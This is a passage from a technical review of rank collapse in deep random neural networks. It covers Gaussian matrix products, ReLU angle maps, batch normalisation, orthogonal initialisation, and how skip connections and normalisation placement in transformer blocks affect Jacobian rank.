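*On the largest Lyapunov exponent for products of Gaussian matrices* (2013) gives the expansion $\psi(z)\approx\ln z-\frac1{2z}-\frac1{12z^2}$. For a width of 32, this yields $\psi(16)\approx2.7410$ and $\psi(15.5)\approx2.7082$, so each layer multiplies the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest by about $e^{-0.0164}\approx0.984$. For the smallest singular value, $\psi(0.5)\approx-1.9635$, and each layer multiplies its ratio to the largest by about 0.095. After 100 layers, the second-largest singular value is about 0.19 times the largest, and the smallest is about $10^{-102}$ times.

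The matrix is still invertible in exact arithmetic. But with the PyTorch tolerance that Daneshmand and colleagues used, only about seven of the 32 singular values count as non-zero after 100 layers, and only one does after about 770. These figures use the limiting rates, but at 100 layers the logarithm of a vector's length still has a standard deviation of about 1.25, so the second singular value in a particular network can be well above or below 0.19 times the first.

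In wider networks, the largest singular values stay similar for more layers, but the smallest shrinks faster. For large width $d$, the second singular value shrinks relative to the largest by a factor of about $1-\frac1{2d}$ per layer, so it takes about $2d$ layers to fall to 37% of the largest. With 1,000 units, it is still at about 95% after 100 layers. The smallest singular value's factor per layer drops from 0.095 at width 32 to 0.017 at width 1,000.

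Feng and colleagues simulated a linear network of 50 layers with 1,000 units each on Gaussian noise. Under three initialisation schemes, the numerical ranks of the Jacobian and of the features fell exponentially with depth. In a linear network both ranks depend on the same product of weights, so their agreement is weak evidence about nonlinear networks.

### Which random layers cause collapse

Feng and colleagues also state a theorem for layers that are not Gaussian. They assume that the layers' Jacobians are independent draws from one distribution, with a mild condition on the size of their logarithms, and conclude that the numerical rank must fall below full rank as depth grows. This is too strong as stated, because random orthogonal matrices, which only rotate and reflect, meet the conditions, yet every singular value of their product is 1, so the product keeps full numerical rank. The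 independence assumption is also doubtful for nonlinear networks, where a layer's Jacobian depends on the features it receives, which depend on the earlier weights.

A classical theorem from Bougerol's book on random matrix products, which Daneshmand and colleagues use, gives conditions under which the rescaled product approaches rank one. The possible matrices must be able to contract, meaning that some sequence of their products, after rescaling, approaches a rank-one matrix. They must also not preserve any finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces. Products of orthogonal matrices do not approach rank one because orthogonal matrices cannot contract.

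Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, do not prevent this near-dependence. In a linear residual network, each layer multiplies the features by $I+\gamma W$, where $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the random part. This matrix can stretch a single axis and leave the others unchanged. The powers of such a matrix approach rank one after rescaling, so products of the layer matrices can contract toward rank one. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the rescaled product converges to a rank-one matrix when the entries of $W$ are standard Gaussian. For uniformly distributed entries, they prove convergence along a sequence of increasing depths.

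The lemma doesn't include a rate, but expanding for small $\gamma$ gives one. If $\gamma^2d$ is well below 1, the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrinks by a fraction of about $\gamma^2$ per layer. With $\gamma=0.01$, the ratio takes about 10,000 layers to fall to 37% of its starting value. A weak random part with fixed $\gamma$ therefore delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. Daneshmand and colleagues note that avoiding collapse without normalisation requires shrinking $\gamma$ as the network gets deeper.

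### Why "rank can only fall" does not apply to the feature matrix

Feng and colleagues' best-known result, the "principle of rank diminishing", is that the rank of a network's input-output Jacobian never rises with depth. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and the rank of a matrix product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors.

In a linear network the same argument covers the feature matrix, because $H_L=H_{L-1}W_L$. It fails once there is an activation function, because applying a nonlinear function to each entry of a matrix can raise the matrix's rank. When a single tanh unit feeds a layer of 1,000 tanh units with random biases, the Jacobian has rank at most 1 from the single unit onwards, but by Holzmüller's theorem the wide layer's features still have exact rank 1,000 on 1,000 inputs. The features in every layer after the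 single unit lie on a curve, but a curve can span 1,000 dimensions. The Jacobian's rank is the number of directions in which the features can move locally, while the rank of $H$ is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains them all.

Even for the Jacobian, the principle guarantees only that the exact rank cannot rise. For random ReLU networks, the rank itself follows from a result in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023). If no layer is narrower than the input, then for almost all weights the rank at an input is the smaller of the input dimension and the lowest number of active units (those with positive output) in any layer. In a network without biases, each unit is active with probability one half. With 128 input coordinates and 32 layers of 128 units, the layer with the fewest active units typically has about 52, so the Jacobian's exact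 rank is also about 52. With 10 input coordinates and 20 layers of 10 units, the median rank is 2.

Feng and colleagues also measured the numerical rank of the part of the Jacobian belonging to a central image patch in six networks trained on ImageNet. The rank fell from layer to layer in all six. Training had already shaped these networks, including their low-dimensional final features, so the measurements cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of training.

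### How ReLU layers pull inputs together

For nonlinear networks it is easier to follow the angle between two inputs than the whole spectrum. Take two inputs of equal length at an angle $\theta$, and a ReLU layer with Gaussian weights and no biases. After rescaling, a unit's weighted sums for the two inputs, $u$ and $v$, are standard Gaussians with correlation $\cos\theta$. Write them as $u=R\cos a$ and $v=R\cos(a-\theta)$, where the angle $a$ is uniform and $R^2$ has mean 2. Both sums are positive when $a$ lies between $\theta-\frac\pi2$ and $\frac\pi2$, so

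$$\mathbb E[\operatorname{ReLU}(u)\operatorname{ReLU}(v)]=\frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos a\,\cos(a-\theta)\,da=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

The mean of $\operatorname{ReLU}(u)^2$ is $\frac12$. In a very wide layer, averages over units equal these expected values, and the cosine between the two feature vectors is

$$\cos\theta'=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

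Jakub and Nica (2024), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trace the underlying integral to Cho and Saul (2009). For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine between their representations rises from 0 to 0.318, then 0.494, then 0.605 over the first three layers.

This map also extends the earlier calculation for 1,000 perpendicular inputs to any depth. If $c$ is the cosine after a given layer, one eigenvalue of $HH^\top$ is proportional to $1+999c$ and the other 999 are proportional to $1-c$. In the limit of infinite width, this gives the following values.

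| ReLU layers | Cosine | Angle | Stable rank | Effective rank | Exact rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 71° | 3.1 | 956 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60° | 2.0 | 928 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 53° | 1.7 | 904 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 29° | 1.15 | 773 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 5° | 1.004 | about 175 | 1,000 |

Stable rank collapses almost completely within a few layers, while effective rank falls far more slowly because the other 999 directions are small but equal in size. So whether a ten-layer random ReLU network has "collapsed" depends on the measure.

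### The role of the activation's mean

The cosine rises because ReLU outputs have a positive mean. As a power series in the old cosine $c$, the new cosine is

$$\cos\theta'=\frac1\pi+\frac c2+\frac{c^2}{2\pi}+\frac{c^4}{24\pi}+\cdots$$

The constant term is the squared mean of a ReLU output, $\frac1{2\pi}$, divided by its mean square, $\frac12$. It raises a cosine of 0 to $1/\pi$ because the outputs share the same positive average even when the two weighted sums are independent. The map sends a cosine of 1 to 1, and its slope, $(\pi-\theta)/\pi$, is below 1 for every angle $\theta$ above zero. The new cosine therefore exceeds the old one whenever the old one is below 1, so the angle between any two inputs that are not parallel shrinks at each layer.

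The angle shrinks slowly once it is small. The map is then $\theta'\approx\theta-\theta^2/(3\pi)$, so the angle after $\ell$ layers is roughly $3\pi/\ell$. A ReLU unit affects the angle between two inputs differently from a linear unit only if it is active on one input and inactive on the other. This happens with probability $\theta/\pi$, which is 50% for perpendicular inputs and falls to 16% after ten layers and 3% after 100. Deep in the network, most units are therefore active on both inputs or inactive on both, and the layer acts on the pair almost as a linear layer would.

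### What finite width adds

A nearly linear layer should bring back the effect of random matrix products, which the infinite-width map leaves out. Jakub and Nica calculate it. For small angles and large widths they find

$$\ln\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1}\approx\ln\sin^2\theta_\ell-\frac{2}{3\pi}\theta_\ell-\rho(d),\qquad \rho(d)\approx\frac2d .$$

The middle term is the infinite-width effect, and it fades as the angle shrinks. The last term does not fade, so at finite width the angle falls exponentially with depth instead of in proportion to $1/\ell$. The size of the last term is consistent with the linear case, where the exponents above imply that $\ln\sin^2\theta$ falls by about $1/d$ per layer on average. A ReLU layer has only about $d/2$ active units, and replacing $d$ by $d/2$ gives $2/d$.

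The two terms are equal at an angle of $3\pi/d$, which the infinite-width map reaches after roughly $d$ layers. Infinite-width results are therefore a reasonable approximation for networks much shallower than they are wide, but become poor as depth approaches width.

Random variation between networks matters at smaller depths. Jakub and Nica find that each layer of width $d$ adds a variance of about $8/d$ to $\ln\sin^2\theta$, while the infinite-width map has no variance. They tested this on 5,000 random networks with 256 units per layer, starting from an angle of 0.1 radians. After 30 layers, their formula gives a typical angle of about 0.067 radians, compared with 0.076 from the infinite-width map, but one standard deviation multiplies or divides the angle by about 1.6. Their predicted distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the simulated one at both the first and thirtieth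 layers.

They also tested whether the predicted angle at initialisation is related to accuracy after training. For 45 network shapes, they predicted the angle that two perpendicular inputs would form after passing through the untrained network, then trained each network ten times on each of three image data sets. Networks with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy. But each run lasted only one pass through the data, and the shapes differed in depth and width as well as in angle. The result is therefore better evidence that the angle can help screen out poor designs than that small angles cause poor accuracy.

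### Centred activations raise the rank

If the mean of the activation pulls features together, removing it should have the opposite effect. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove a version of this for the correlations between units, that is, for the columns of $H$. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- the weighted sums entering the layer are jointly Gaussian across inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1;
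- the activation $\phi$ is nonlinear;
- on a standard Gaussian input, $\phi$ has mean 0 and variance 1.

Let $C$ be the matrix of correlations between the units' weighted sums. The activation changes each correlation $r$ to

$$K(r)=\sum_{k\ge1}w_kr^k,\qquad w_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1 .$$

The weights $w_k$ come from expanding $\phi$ in Hermite polynomials, which are perpendicular to one another under the Gaussian distribution. Because $\phi$ has mean zero, there is no constant term. Since $|r|^k\le|r|$, every correlation shrinks or keeps its size. The diagonal of the correlation matrix stays at 1, so the participation ratio, $d^2$ divided by the sum of the squared entries, cannot fall. Joudaki and colleagues bound the gain from below:

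$$\frac{\operatorname{PR}(K(C))}{\operatorname{PR}(C)}\ge1+\frac{1-w_1}{1+w_1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2(1-C_{ij}^2)}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2}.$$

The participation ratio can stay the same only if the activation is linear or every correlation is 0, 1 or −1.

Subtracting the mean can determine whether a ReLU raises or lowers a layer's participation ratio. In a layer of 100 units where every pair of weighted sums has correlation 0.5, the participation ratio of $C$ is about 3.9. A ReLU with its mean subtracted and its variance rescaled to 1 has $w_1\approx0.73$ and reduces each correlation to 0.426. This raises the participation ratio to about 5.3, a gain of 36%, compared with the 11% that the theorem guarantees. Without subtracting the mean, the cosine between two units' outputs rises from 0.5 to 0.609, and the participation ratio falls to about 2.7.

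The claims that nonlinearity raises rank and that depth lowers it are therefore compatible. The theorem covers one layer whose weighted sums have mean 0 across inputs. In a plain ReLU network, this condition fails from the second layer on because the incoming features share a common component, which accounts for about 87% of their squared length after ten layers. Most units then have weighted sums of the same sign on nearly all inputs, so ReLU acts almost linearly on them.

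Subtracting the mean and rescaling after every ReLU layer reverses the drift in a very wide network. If two inputs start with cosine 0.5, their cosine falls to 0.426, 0.356 and 0.291 over three layers. Nearly parallel inputs also separate, since each layer multiplies the difference between their cosine and 1 by about 1.47. At any moderate width, this separation outweighs the pull of order $1/d$ from the random matrices.

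### Exact dependence in deep ReLU networks

In random ReLU networks, the hidden features are exactly linearly dependent with positive probability, unlike in tanh networks with random biases. Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues suggest that related redundancies become common as depth grows. The redundancies they study are hidden symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged, other than reordering units or rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

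One source of hidden symmetries is a linear relation among features. Suppose that every feature vector $h$ a layer can produce satisfies $a^\top h=c$ for some fixed $a$ and $c$. Then changing the weights of a unit in the next layer from $w$ to $w+ta$ and its bias from $b$ to $b-tc$ leaves its output unchanged, for every number $t$. Grigsby and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the relation need only hold where the next unit is active. Hidden symmetries can also arise without linear dependence among features. For example, if two units in successive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect.

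To see how common hidden symmetries are, they estimated the functional dimension of random networks, which is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. They drew 5,000 networks of each shape, with one output and as many input coordinates as units per layer, and computed the rank of the matrix of gradients at many random inputs. The following shares of networks reached the largest possible functional dimension, which indicates that a network has no hidden symmetries.

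| Units per layer | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Depth made full functional dimension rare at every width tested. Wider networks had it more often only because their input dimension was also larger. When the input dimension was fixed at five, widening the hidden layers slightly lowered the share of networks with full functional dimension. The true shares could be higher than estimated, because a finite set of inputs may not reveal every effect of the weights.

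In the shallower networks, the functional dimensions clustered at values one layer width apart. A unit that is always off lowers the functional dimension by about twice the width, and a pair of units that are never active together lowers it by one. A single linear relation among a layer's features would leave one free direction in each unit of the next layer, lowering the functional dimension by exactly the width. That matches the spacing of the clusters, but Grigsby and colleagues leave the cause open.

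### Rank collapse and training

Daneshmand and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that rank collapse accompanies a failure to learn. They built ReLU networks with 128 units per layer and between 1 and 32 layers, using PyTorch's standard initialisation. They measured the numerical rank of the last hidden layer, then trained each network for 75 passes through Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes, using the best learning rate from a search. The rank collapsed with depth, and networks with more than about 10 layers learned essentially nothing. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs over a batch of inputs, kept a high rank and still trained at 32 layers.

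Their explanation concerns the gradients of the final classification layer. For input $i$, the gradient with respect to the weights of output unit $k$ is

$$g_{ik}=e_{ik}\,h_i ,$$

where $h_i$ is the input's feature vector and $e_{ik}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. If the features have rank one, every $h_i$ is a multiple of the same vector $h$, so all these gradients lie on one line. Training can then move the weights of each output unit only along that line, whatever the images show.

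When the feature vectors of all inputs lie on one line, they can be written as $h_i=c_ih$, with $c_i\ge0$ because ReLU features are never negative. Without biases, the class scores for input $i$ are then $c_i$ times one fixed set of scores, so every input gets the same top class whatever the final weights are. The earlier layers would have to make the features of different inputs point in different directions before the final layer could assign different classes.

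Daneshmand and colleagues tested this in VGG19, a 19-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Without batch normalisation, the gradients of different inputs were perfectly aligned. Replacing the photographs with random noise hardly changed the training loss curve, and a learning rate 100 times larger did not help. They conclude that deep networks fail to train partly because gradients are small, which is the usual explanation, and partly because the gradient's direction no longer carries information about the input.

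The depth experiment alone cannot separate these two problems, because the deep networks that failed had tiny signals as well as collapsed ones. PyTorch's standard initialisation draws weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, which, ignoring biases, divides the squared length of the features by about six at every ReLU layer. After ten layers the features are nearly 8,000 times shorter.

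An intervention by Daneshmand and colleagues gives better evidence about cause. Before training on any labels, they adjusted the weights by gradient ascent to increase the participation ratio of the features. Plain networks prepared this way trained even at large depth, and very deep ones learned faster than networks with batch normalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, 32-layer networks trained better with more of this preparation. The procedure changes all the weights, so it may also correct the size of the signals. But it shows that plain ReLU networks fail to train because of their starting weights, not because of depth alone.

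## Normalisation, skip connections and width in random networks

Hidden features become nearly linearly dependent with depth because of the initial weights and the way the layers connect, and a designer can change both. Orthogonal weights, normalisation, skip connections and wider hidden layers all counter this before training starts, but they don't all preserve the rank of the same matrix. A design can keep the rank of the input-output Jacobian high while the features in the feature matrix $H$ still become nearly dependent.

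### Orthogonal weights and dynamical isometry

Orthogonal matrices stretch all directions equally, unlike Gaussian ones. In a deep linear network with square orthogonal weights, all singular values of the Jacobian are therefore 1 at any depth, and $H$ has the same singular values as the input matrix.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, asked how much of this survives an activation function. Their target is dynamical isometry, the condition that every singular value of the input-output Jacobian stays close to 1. An error signal travelling backwards through such a network keeps its length, whatever its direction. After $L$ layers the Jacobian is

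$$J=D_LW_L\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where each $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes at that layer's units. Isometry therefore puts conditions on the slopes as well as the weights.

Let $p$ be the fraction of units with slope 1, the others having slope 0, and scale the weights so that the mean squared singular value is 1. In the limit of infinite width, the variance of the squared singular values is then $L/p$ for Gaussian weights and $(1-p)L/p$ for orthogonal ones. A linear network has $p=1$, so orthogonal weights reduce the variance from $L$ to 0. A ReLU network has $p=\frac12$, so they reduce it only from $2L$ to $L$. This is because ReLU zeroes half the rows of the orthogonal matrix in each layer, and the weights must be $\sqrt2$ times larger to compensate, so half of the layer's squared singular values are 0 and the other half are 2.

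Hard tanh, which clips values to the range from −1 to 1, can avoid this problem, but ReLU cannot. Smaller weighted sums lead to fewer clipped units, and keeping the unclipped fraction $p$ near $1-1/L$ in a network of $L$ layers holds the variance near 1 at any depth. With 200 layers, only about one unit in 200 can be clipped, so the network starts out almost linear.

Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10, using four optimisers and the best learning rate for each. All the networks started with a Jacobian whose mean squared singular value was 1, which rules out vanishing or exploding gradients as the explanation for differences between them. Nearly linear tanh networks with orthogonal weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. That comparison changes the activation as well as the conditioning, so comparing tanh networks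 with each other better isolates the effect of conditioning. Replacing orthogonal weights with Gaussian ones slowed the nearly linear tanh network markedly but made little difference to a tanh network with larger weights, as the theory predicts. Starting with a small departure from linearity, rather than as close to linear as possible, kept the Jacobian better conditioned later in training and gave the highest test accuracy.

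*Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) proposes a different way out for ReLU. Each unit gets a twin with exactly opposite incoming weights, and the weight matrix between two hidden layers is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}W_0&-W_0\\-W_0&W_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If one unit in a pair has weighted sum $u$, the pair outputs $\operatorname{ReLU}(u)$ and $\operatorname{ReLU}(-u)$. The next layer subtracts the second output from the first, which gives $u$ again. The network is therefore exactly linear at the start of training, and with orthogonal $W_0$ its weighted sums have perfect dynamical isometry.

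Mirroring can, however, make the hidden features linearly dependent. Without biases, the columns of $H$ in a mirrored layer span the same space as the $d/2$ columns $\operatorname{ReLU}(u_j)$ and the $d/2$ columns $u_j$. The $u_j$ are linear functions of the input, so their rank cannot exceed the input dimension. With 10 input coordinates and 100 units, $H$ has rank at most 60, so on every data set at least 40 of the 100 features are exact linear combinations of the others.

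Absolute-value units can also combine a perfectly conditioned Jacobian with near dependence. Their slope is 1 or −1 everywhere, so with orthogonal weights the Jacobian's singular values are all exactly 1. But their outputs are never negative, so in a wide network the cosine between the hidden representations of two perpendicular inputs rises to 0.64, 0.77 and 0.84 over three layers, faster than with ReLU.

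### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that it prevents collapse in a simplified network with no activation function and no subtraction of the mean:

$$H_{\ell+1}=\operatorname{BN}\big(H_\ell(I+\gamma W_\ell)\big).$$

Here BN rescales each column of its argument to length $\sqrt n$. The matrix $M=H^\top H/n$ then has ones on its diagonal and the cosines between units elsewhere, and the participation ratio is $d^2/\|M\|_F^2$, where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The theorem bounds its average over infinitely many layers:

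$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^L\operatorname{PR}(H_\ell)\;\ge\;\sqrt{(1-a)\,d}.$$

The constant $a$ is the average of $\sum_i\big((M^2)_{ii}\big)^2$ divided by the average of $\operatorname{tr}(M^3)$, with both averages over the distribution that the features settle into. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that $a<1$, but the bound is of order $\sqrt d$ only if $a$ does not approach 1 as the width grows. In their simulations, $a$ stayed below 0.9 for widths above 10 and fell as the width increased. With 1,000 units and $a=0.9$, the bound guarantees 10 directions.

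The proof follows $\|M\|_F^2$ through one layer. If $\gamma$ is small, its expected change is approximately

$$\gamma^2\Big(2d^2-2\|M\|_F^2-8\operatorname{tr}(M^3)+8\sum_i\big((M^2)_{ii}\big)^2\Big).$$

The term $2d^2$ comes from the random mixing, which correlates the units, and the negative terms come from the rescaling. Once the features have settled, the average change is zero, so the average of $\operatorname{tr}(M^3)$ is at most $d^2/(1-a)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average of $\|M\|_F^2$ to $d^{3/2}/\sqrt{1-a}$, which gives the bound.

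The argument assumes that the inputs have rank $d$, that the weights come from a bounded distribution symmetric around zero, and that $\gamma$ is small. It also assumes that the features settle into the same distribution wherever they start, which cannot be true for every starting matrix. If $H$ has rank one, a small random step cannot flip the sign of any column, and rescaling then restores $H$ exactly, so the features never move away from $H$. The assumption makes sense only for inputs of full rank, and the proof does not establish it for them.

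Simulations suggest that the conclusion holds more broadly than the theorem proves. In networks a million layers deep, with widths from 8 to 256, the number of squared singular values above $n/2$ grew as $\sqrt d$, even without skip connections. These results concern near dependence rather than exact rank. With small $\gamma$, every factor $I+\gamma W_\ell$ is invertible, so the exact rank stays at $d$ with or without normalisation.

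### Does a high initial rank explain successful training?

Daneshmand and colleagues changed the rank in both directions. To lower it, they drew the weights uniformly between 0 and $2/\sqrt d$ instead of between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$. The variance is the same, but all the weights are positive, so every unit's weighted sum contains the same large term, proportional to the sum of the incoming features. This makes the units near copies of one another before normalisation, and rescaling cannot separate them. Batch-normalised networks initialised this way had low rank and learned much more slowly, and the image networks VGG19 and ResNet-50 could not fit CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation therefore needs weights centred on zero to keep the rank high. Low rank may not be the only cause of the poor training, however, because positive weights also give each weight matrix one very large singular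 value, which can destabilise gradient descent by itself.

They raised the rank with the label-free preparation that made deep plain networks trainable. Training largely preserved the initial differences in rank.

Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, reran the original depth experiment and changed only the scale of the weights. They replaced PyTorch's default initialisation, which shrinks the features at every layer, with that of He and colleagues, which keeps their size constant. Plain ReLU networks then reached high training accuracy even though their last hidden layer had low rank at the start. The original plain networks therefore failed largely because their features shrank, and training at these depths does not require a high initial rank.

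### From $\sqrt d$ directions to perpendicular features

A participation ratio of order $\sqrt d$ is a pessimistic summary when the batch is much smaller than the layer. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, showed that batch normalisation then pushes the feature vectors of different inputs towards being perpendicular. They measure the distance from this state by

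$$V(H)=\Big\|\frac{HH^\top}{\|H\|_F^2}-\frac{I}{n}\Big\|_F ,$$

which determines the participation ratio, since $\operatorname{PR}(H)=n/(1+nV^2)$. For linear networks with Gaussian weights, they prove

$$\mathbb E\,V(H_{\ell+1})\le2\Big(1-\frac{2s}{3}\Big)^{\ell}+\frac{3n}{s\sqrt d}.$$

The theorem assumes that in every layer, after $H$ is scaled so that its squared singular values sum to 1, the smallest of them is at least $s$. The paper defines $s$ without the square, but the proof needs it. Since there are $n$ squared singular values, $s$ is at most $1/n$, and the last term is at least $3n^2/\sqrt d$. For a batch of 10 inputs, that is below 1 only for widths above 90,000. $V$ never exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no information at ordinary widths.

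The experiments look much better than the bound. $V$ fell exponentially for about 20 layers and then fluctuated around a level roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. Expanding one layer's effect around perpendicular features explains that level. Rescaling shrinks a small deviation by a factor of $n/(n+2)$, and the new random weights add a deviation with a squared size of about $1/d$. The two balance at $V^2\approx n/(4d)$, which gives

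$$\operatorname{PR}\approx\frac{n}{1+n^2/(4d)}.$$

With 1,000 units, a batch of 10 keeps a participation ratio of about 9.7 and a batch of 30 keeps about 24. The approximation fails for batches much larger than $\sqrt d$, which is about where the earlier $\sqrt d$ result begins to apply.

Orthogonal weights remove the added noise. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a linear batch-normalised network with as many inputs as units, orthogonal weights make the features perpendicular as depth goes to infinity. The features approach this limit exponentially, although in the proof the number of layers required grows at least as the square of the width. Orthogonal weights also prevent gradients from growing exponentially with depth, which Yang and colleagues (2019) proved happens in batch-normalised networks with Gaussian weights. With orthogonal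 weights, Meterez and colleagues bound the expected logarithm of the gradient's size by a constant that depends on the width but not the depth.

The guarantee requires linearly independent inputs because these networks preserve exact dependence but remove near dependence. A batch with a repeated image keeps its exact dependence at every depth, since no linear layer can raise the rank. If one copy differs slightly, the two end up perpendicular. An arbitrarily small change in the input therefore causes a large change in the output, and gradients exploded in experiments with repeated images.

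With ReLU, the features do not become perpendicular. Nachum and colleagues found typical angles of about 75 degrees after 30 layers with full batch normalisation, and about 60 degrees when the mean was not subtracted. When the mean was subtracted without rescaling, all but one of the inputs in a batch converged to a single cluster, and the remaining input ended up far away in a perpendicular direction.

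This arrangement persists from layer to layer. Suppose $n-1$ inputs coincide and a unit's weighted sum for the remaining input is theirs plus $g$. Subtracting the mean gives the remaining input the value $\frac{n-1}{n}g$ and the others $-\frac gn$. After ReLU, only the remaining input has a nonzero value if $g$ is positive, and only the others do if $g$ is negative. No unit is active on both the remaining input and the others, so their feature vectors are perpendicular, and $H$ has rank 2 however large the batch. Theory for linear networks does not predict this, because subtracting the mean has no effect after the first layer in such networks.

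Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach also made features perpendicular without normalisation, by computing each layer's weights from the singular value decomposition of the features entering it. With these weights, ReLU networks with 800 units per layer and up to 75 layers trained on CIFAR-10 without the usual slowdown with depth. The comparison networks used Glorot and Bengio's initialisation, which halves the squared length of ReLU features at each layer, so part of the advantage may again come from signal size.

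### How skip connections restore Jacobian rank

Most deep networks now use skip connections, and the fullest account of their effect on rank is Everett's study of July 2026. It concerns the feedforward block of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers also contain attention layers, which mix information between words, but the study leaves them out. Each block adds the output of a branch to a running vector called the residual stream:

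$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\beta f(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad f(h)=W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,h).$$

The number $\beta$ scales the branch, and $\sigma$ is the activation. The weights are Gaussian with variance $\alpha^2$ divided by the number of incoming connections. Each block multiplies the input-output Jacobian by $I+\beta J_\ell$, where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the branch in block $\ell$.

Let $P$ be the Jacobian from the input to the start of a group of blocks, and let $G$ be the product of the branch Jacobians within the group. Without a skip connection, the Jacobian at the end of the group is $GP$, which has lost whatever $G$ flattened. A skip connection around the group changes it to $P+GP$, which restores the directions still present in $P$. Everett placed one skip connection around every four blocks and plotted the effective rank of the Jacobian against depth. The rank fell through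 each group and jumped up at each skip connection.

How much rank returns depends on the relative sizes of the two terms. Everett defines the branch-to-skip ratio of a block as

$$r_\ell=\frac{\|\beta J_\ell\|_F}{\|I\|_F}=\sqrt p\,\beta\,\alpha^{M},\qquad p=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(z)^2\big],$$

for a residual stream whose entries have a root mean square of 1. $M$ is the number of weight matrices in the branch, and $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. For ReLU, $p=\frac12$, so a standard block with two matrices and $\alpha=\beta=1$ has a ratio of 0.71. At initialisation, ReLU networks with the same $\beta\alpha^M$ have the same Jacobian rank on average, however the product divides between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

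### Post-Norm and Pre-Norm

Transformers normalise each input's vector separately, without reference to a batch. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square. The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream after each addition (Post-Norm), but current models mostly normalise only what enters the branch (Pre-Norm):

$$\text{Post-Norm: } h_\ell=\operatorname{Norm}\big(h_{\ell-1}+\beta f(h_{\ell-1})\big),\qquad\text{Pre-Norm: } h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\beta f\big(\operatorname{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

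In a Pre-Norm network the stream grows because every block adds a vector of roughly fixed length in a nearly perpendicular direction. The stream's mean squared entry after $\ell$ blocks is about $1+\frac12(\beta\alpha^M)^2\ell$ for ReLU. The normalisation before the branch divides the branch's Jacobian by the size of the stream, so the ratio shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt\ell$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, it falls from 0.71 in the first block to 0.10 in block 101. Later blocks change the network's Jacobian less and less, and its effective rank levels off.

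Post-Norm resets the stream to unit size at every block, so the ratio stays at 0.71, each block removes as much as the one before, and the rank collapses. A ReLU network without normalisation also has a constant ratio, because the Jacobian of its branch does not depend on the size of the stream. Everett found that it collapses at the same rate.

Another possible explanation for the collapse was that Post-Norm discards directions. Dividing a vector by its own length makes the result insensitive to changes in that length, so every normalisation removes one direction from the Jacobian. Everett tested this with a version that divides by the same number but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives, which removes no directions. The rank still collapsed. The discarded directions accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank.

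### Scaling the branch by $1/\sqrt L$

The effect of depth follows from multiplying out the factors $I+\beta J_\ell$:

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0}=I+\beta\sum_\ell J_\ell+\beta^2\sum_{\ell<m}J_mJ_\ell+\cdots$$

Each term is a set of paths through the network, and a path's order is the number of branches it passes through. At initialisation the $J_\ell$ are nearly independent, so the $L$ terms of the first sum add like a random walk, and for Post-Norm their sum has size $r\sqrt L$ relative to the identity. At a depth of 384 with $\alpha=\beta=1$, this predicts 13.9, and Everett measured 14. For Pre-Norm, the shrinking ratios give $\sqrt{\ln(1+L/2)}$, which is 2.3 at the same depth, against a measured 2.4. The Pre-Norm value increases with depth, but only to 3.6 at a million blocks, so the apparent levelling-off is a very slow decline.

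The rank starts to fall when these sums become comparable to the identity. Both expressions depend on the settings only through $\beta\alpha^M\sqrt L$, and Everett found that, for each type of normalisation, the effective rank plotted against this quantity follows the same curve at all depths. Setting $\beta=1/\sqrt L$ therefore makes the initial rank independent of depth. The same rule holds for the linear residual networks of the previous section, because their loss of about $\gamma^2$ per layer adds up to a fixed total if $\gamma$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt L$.

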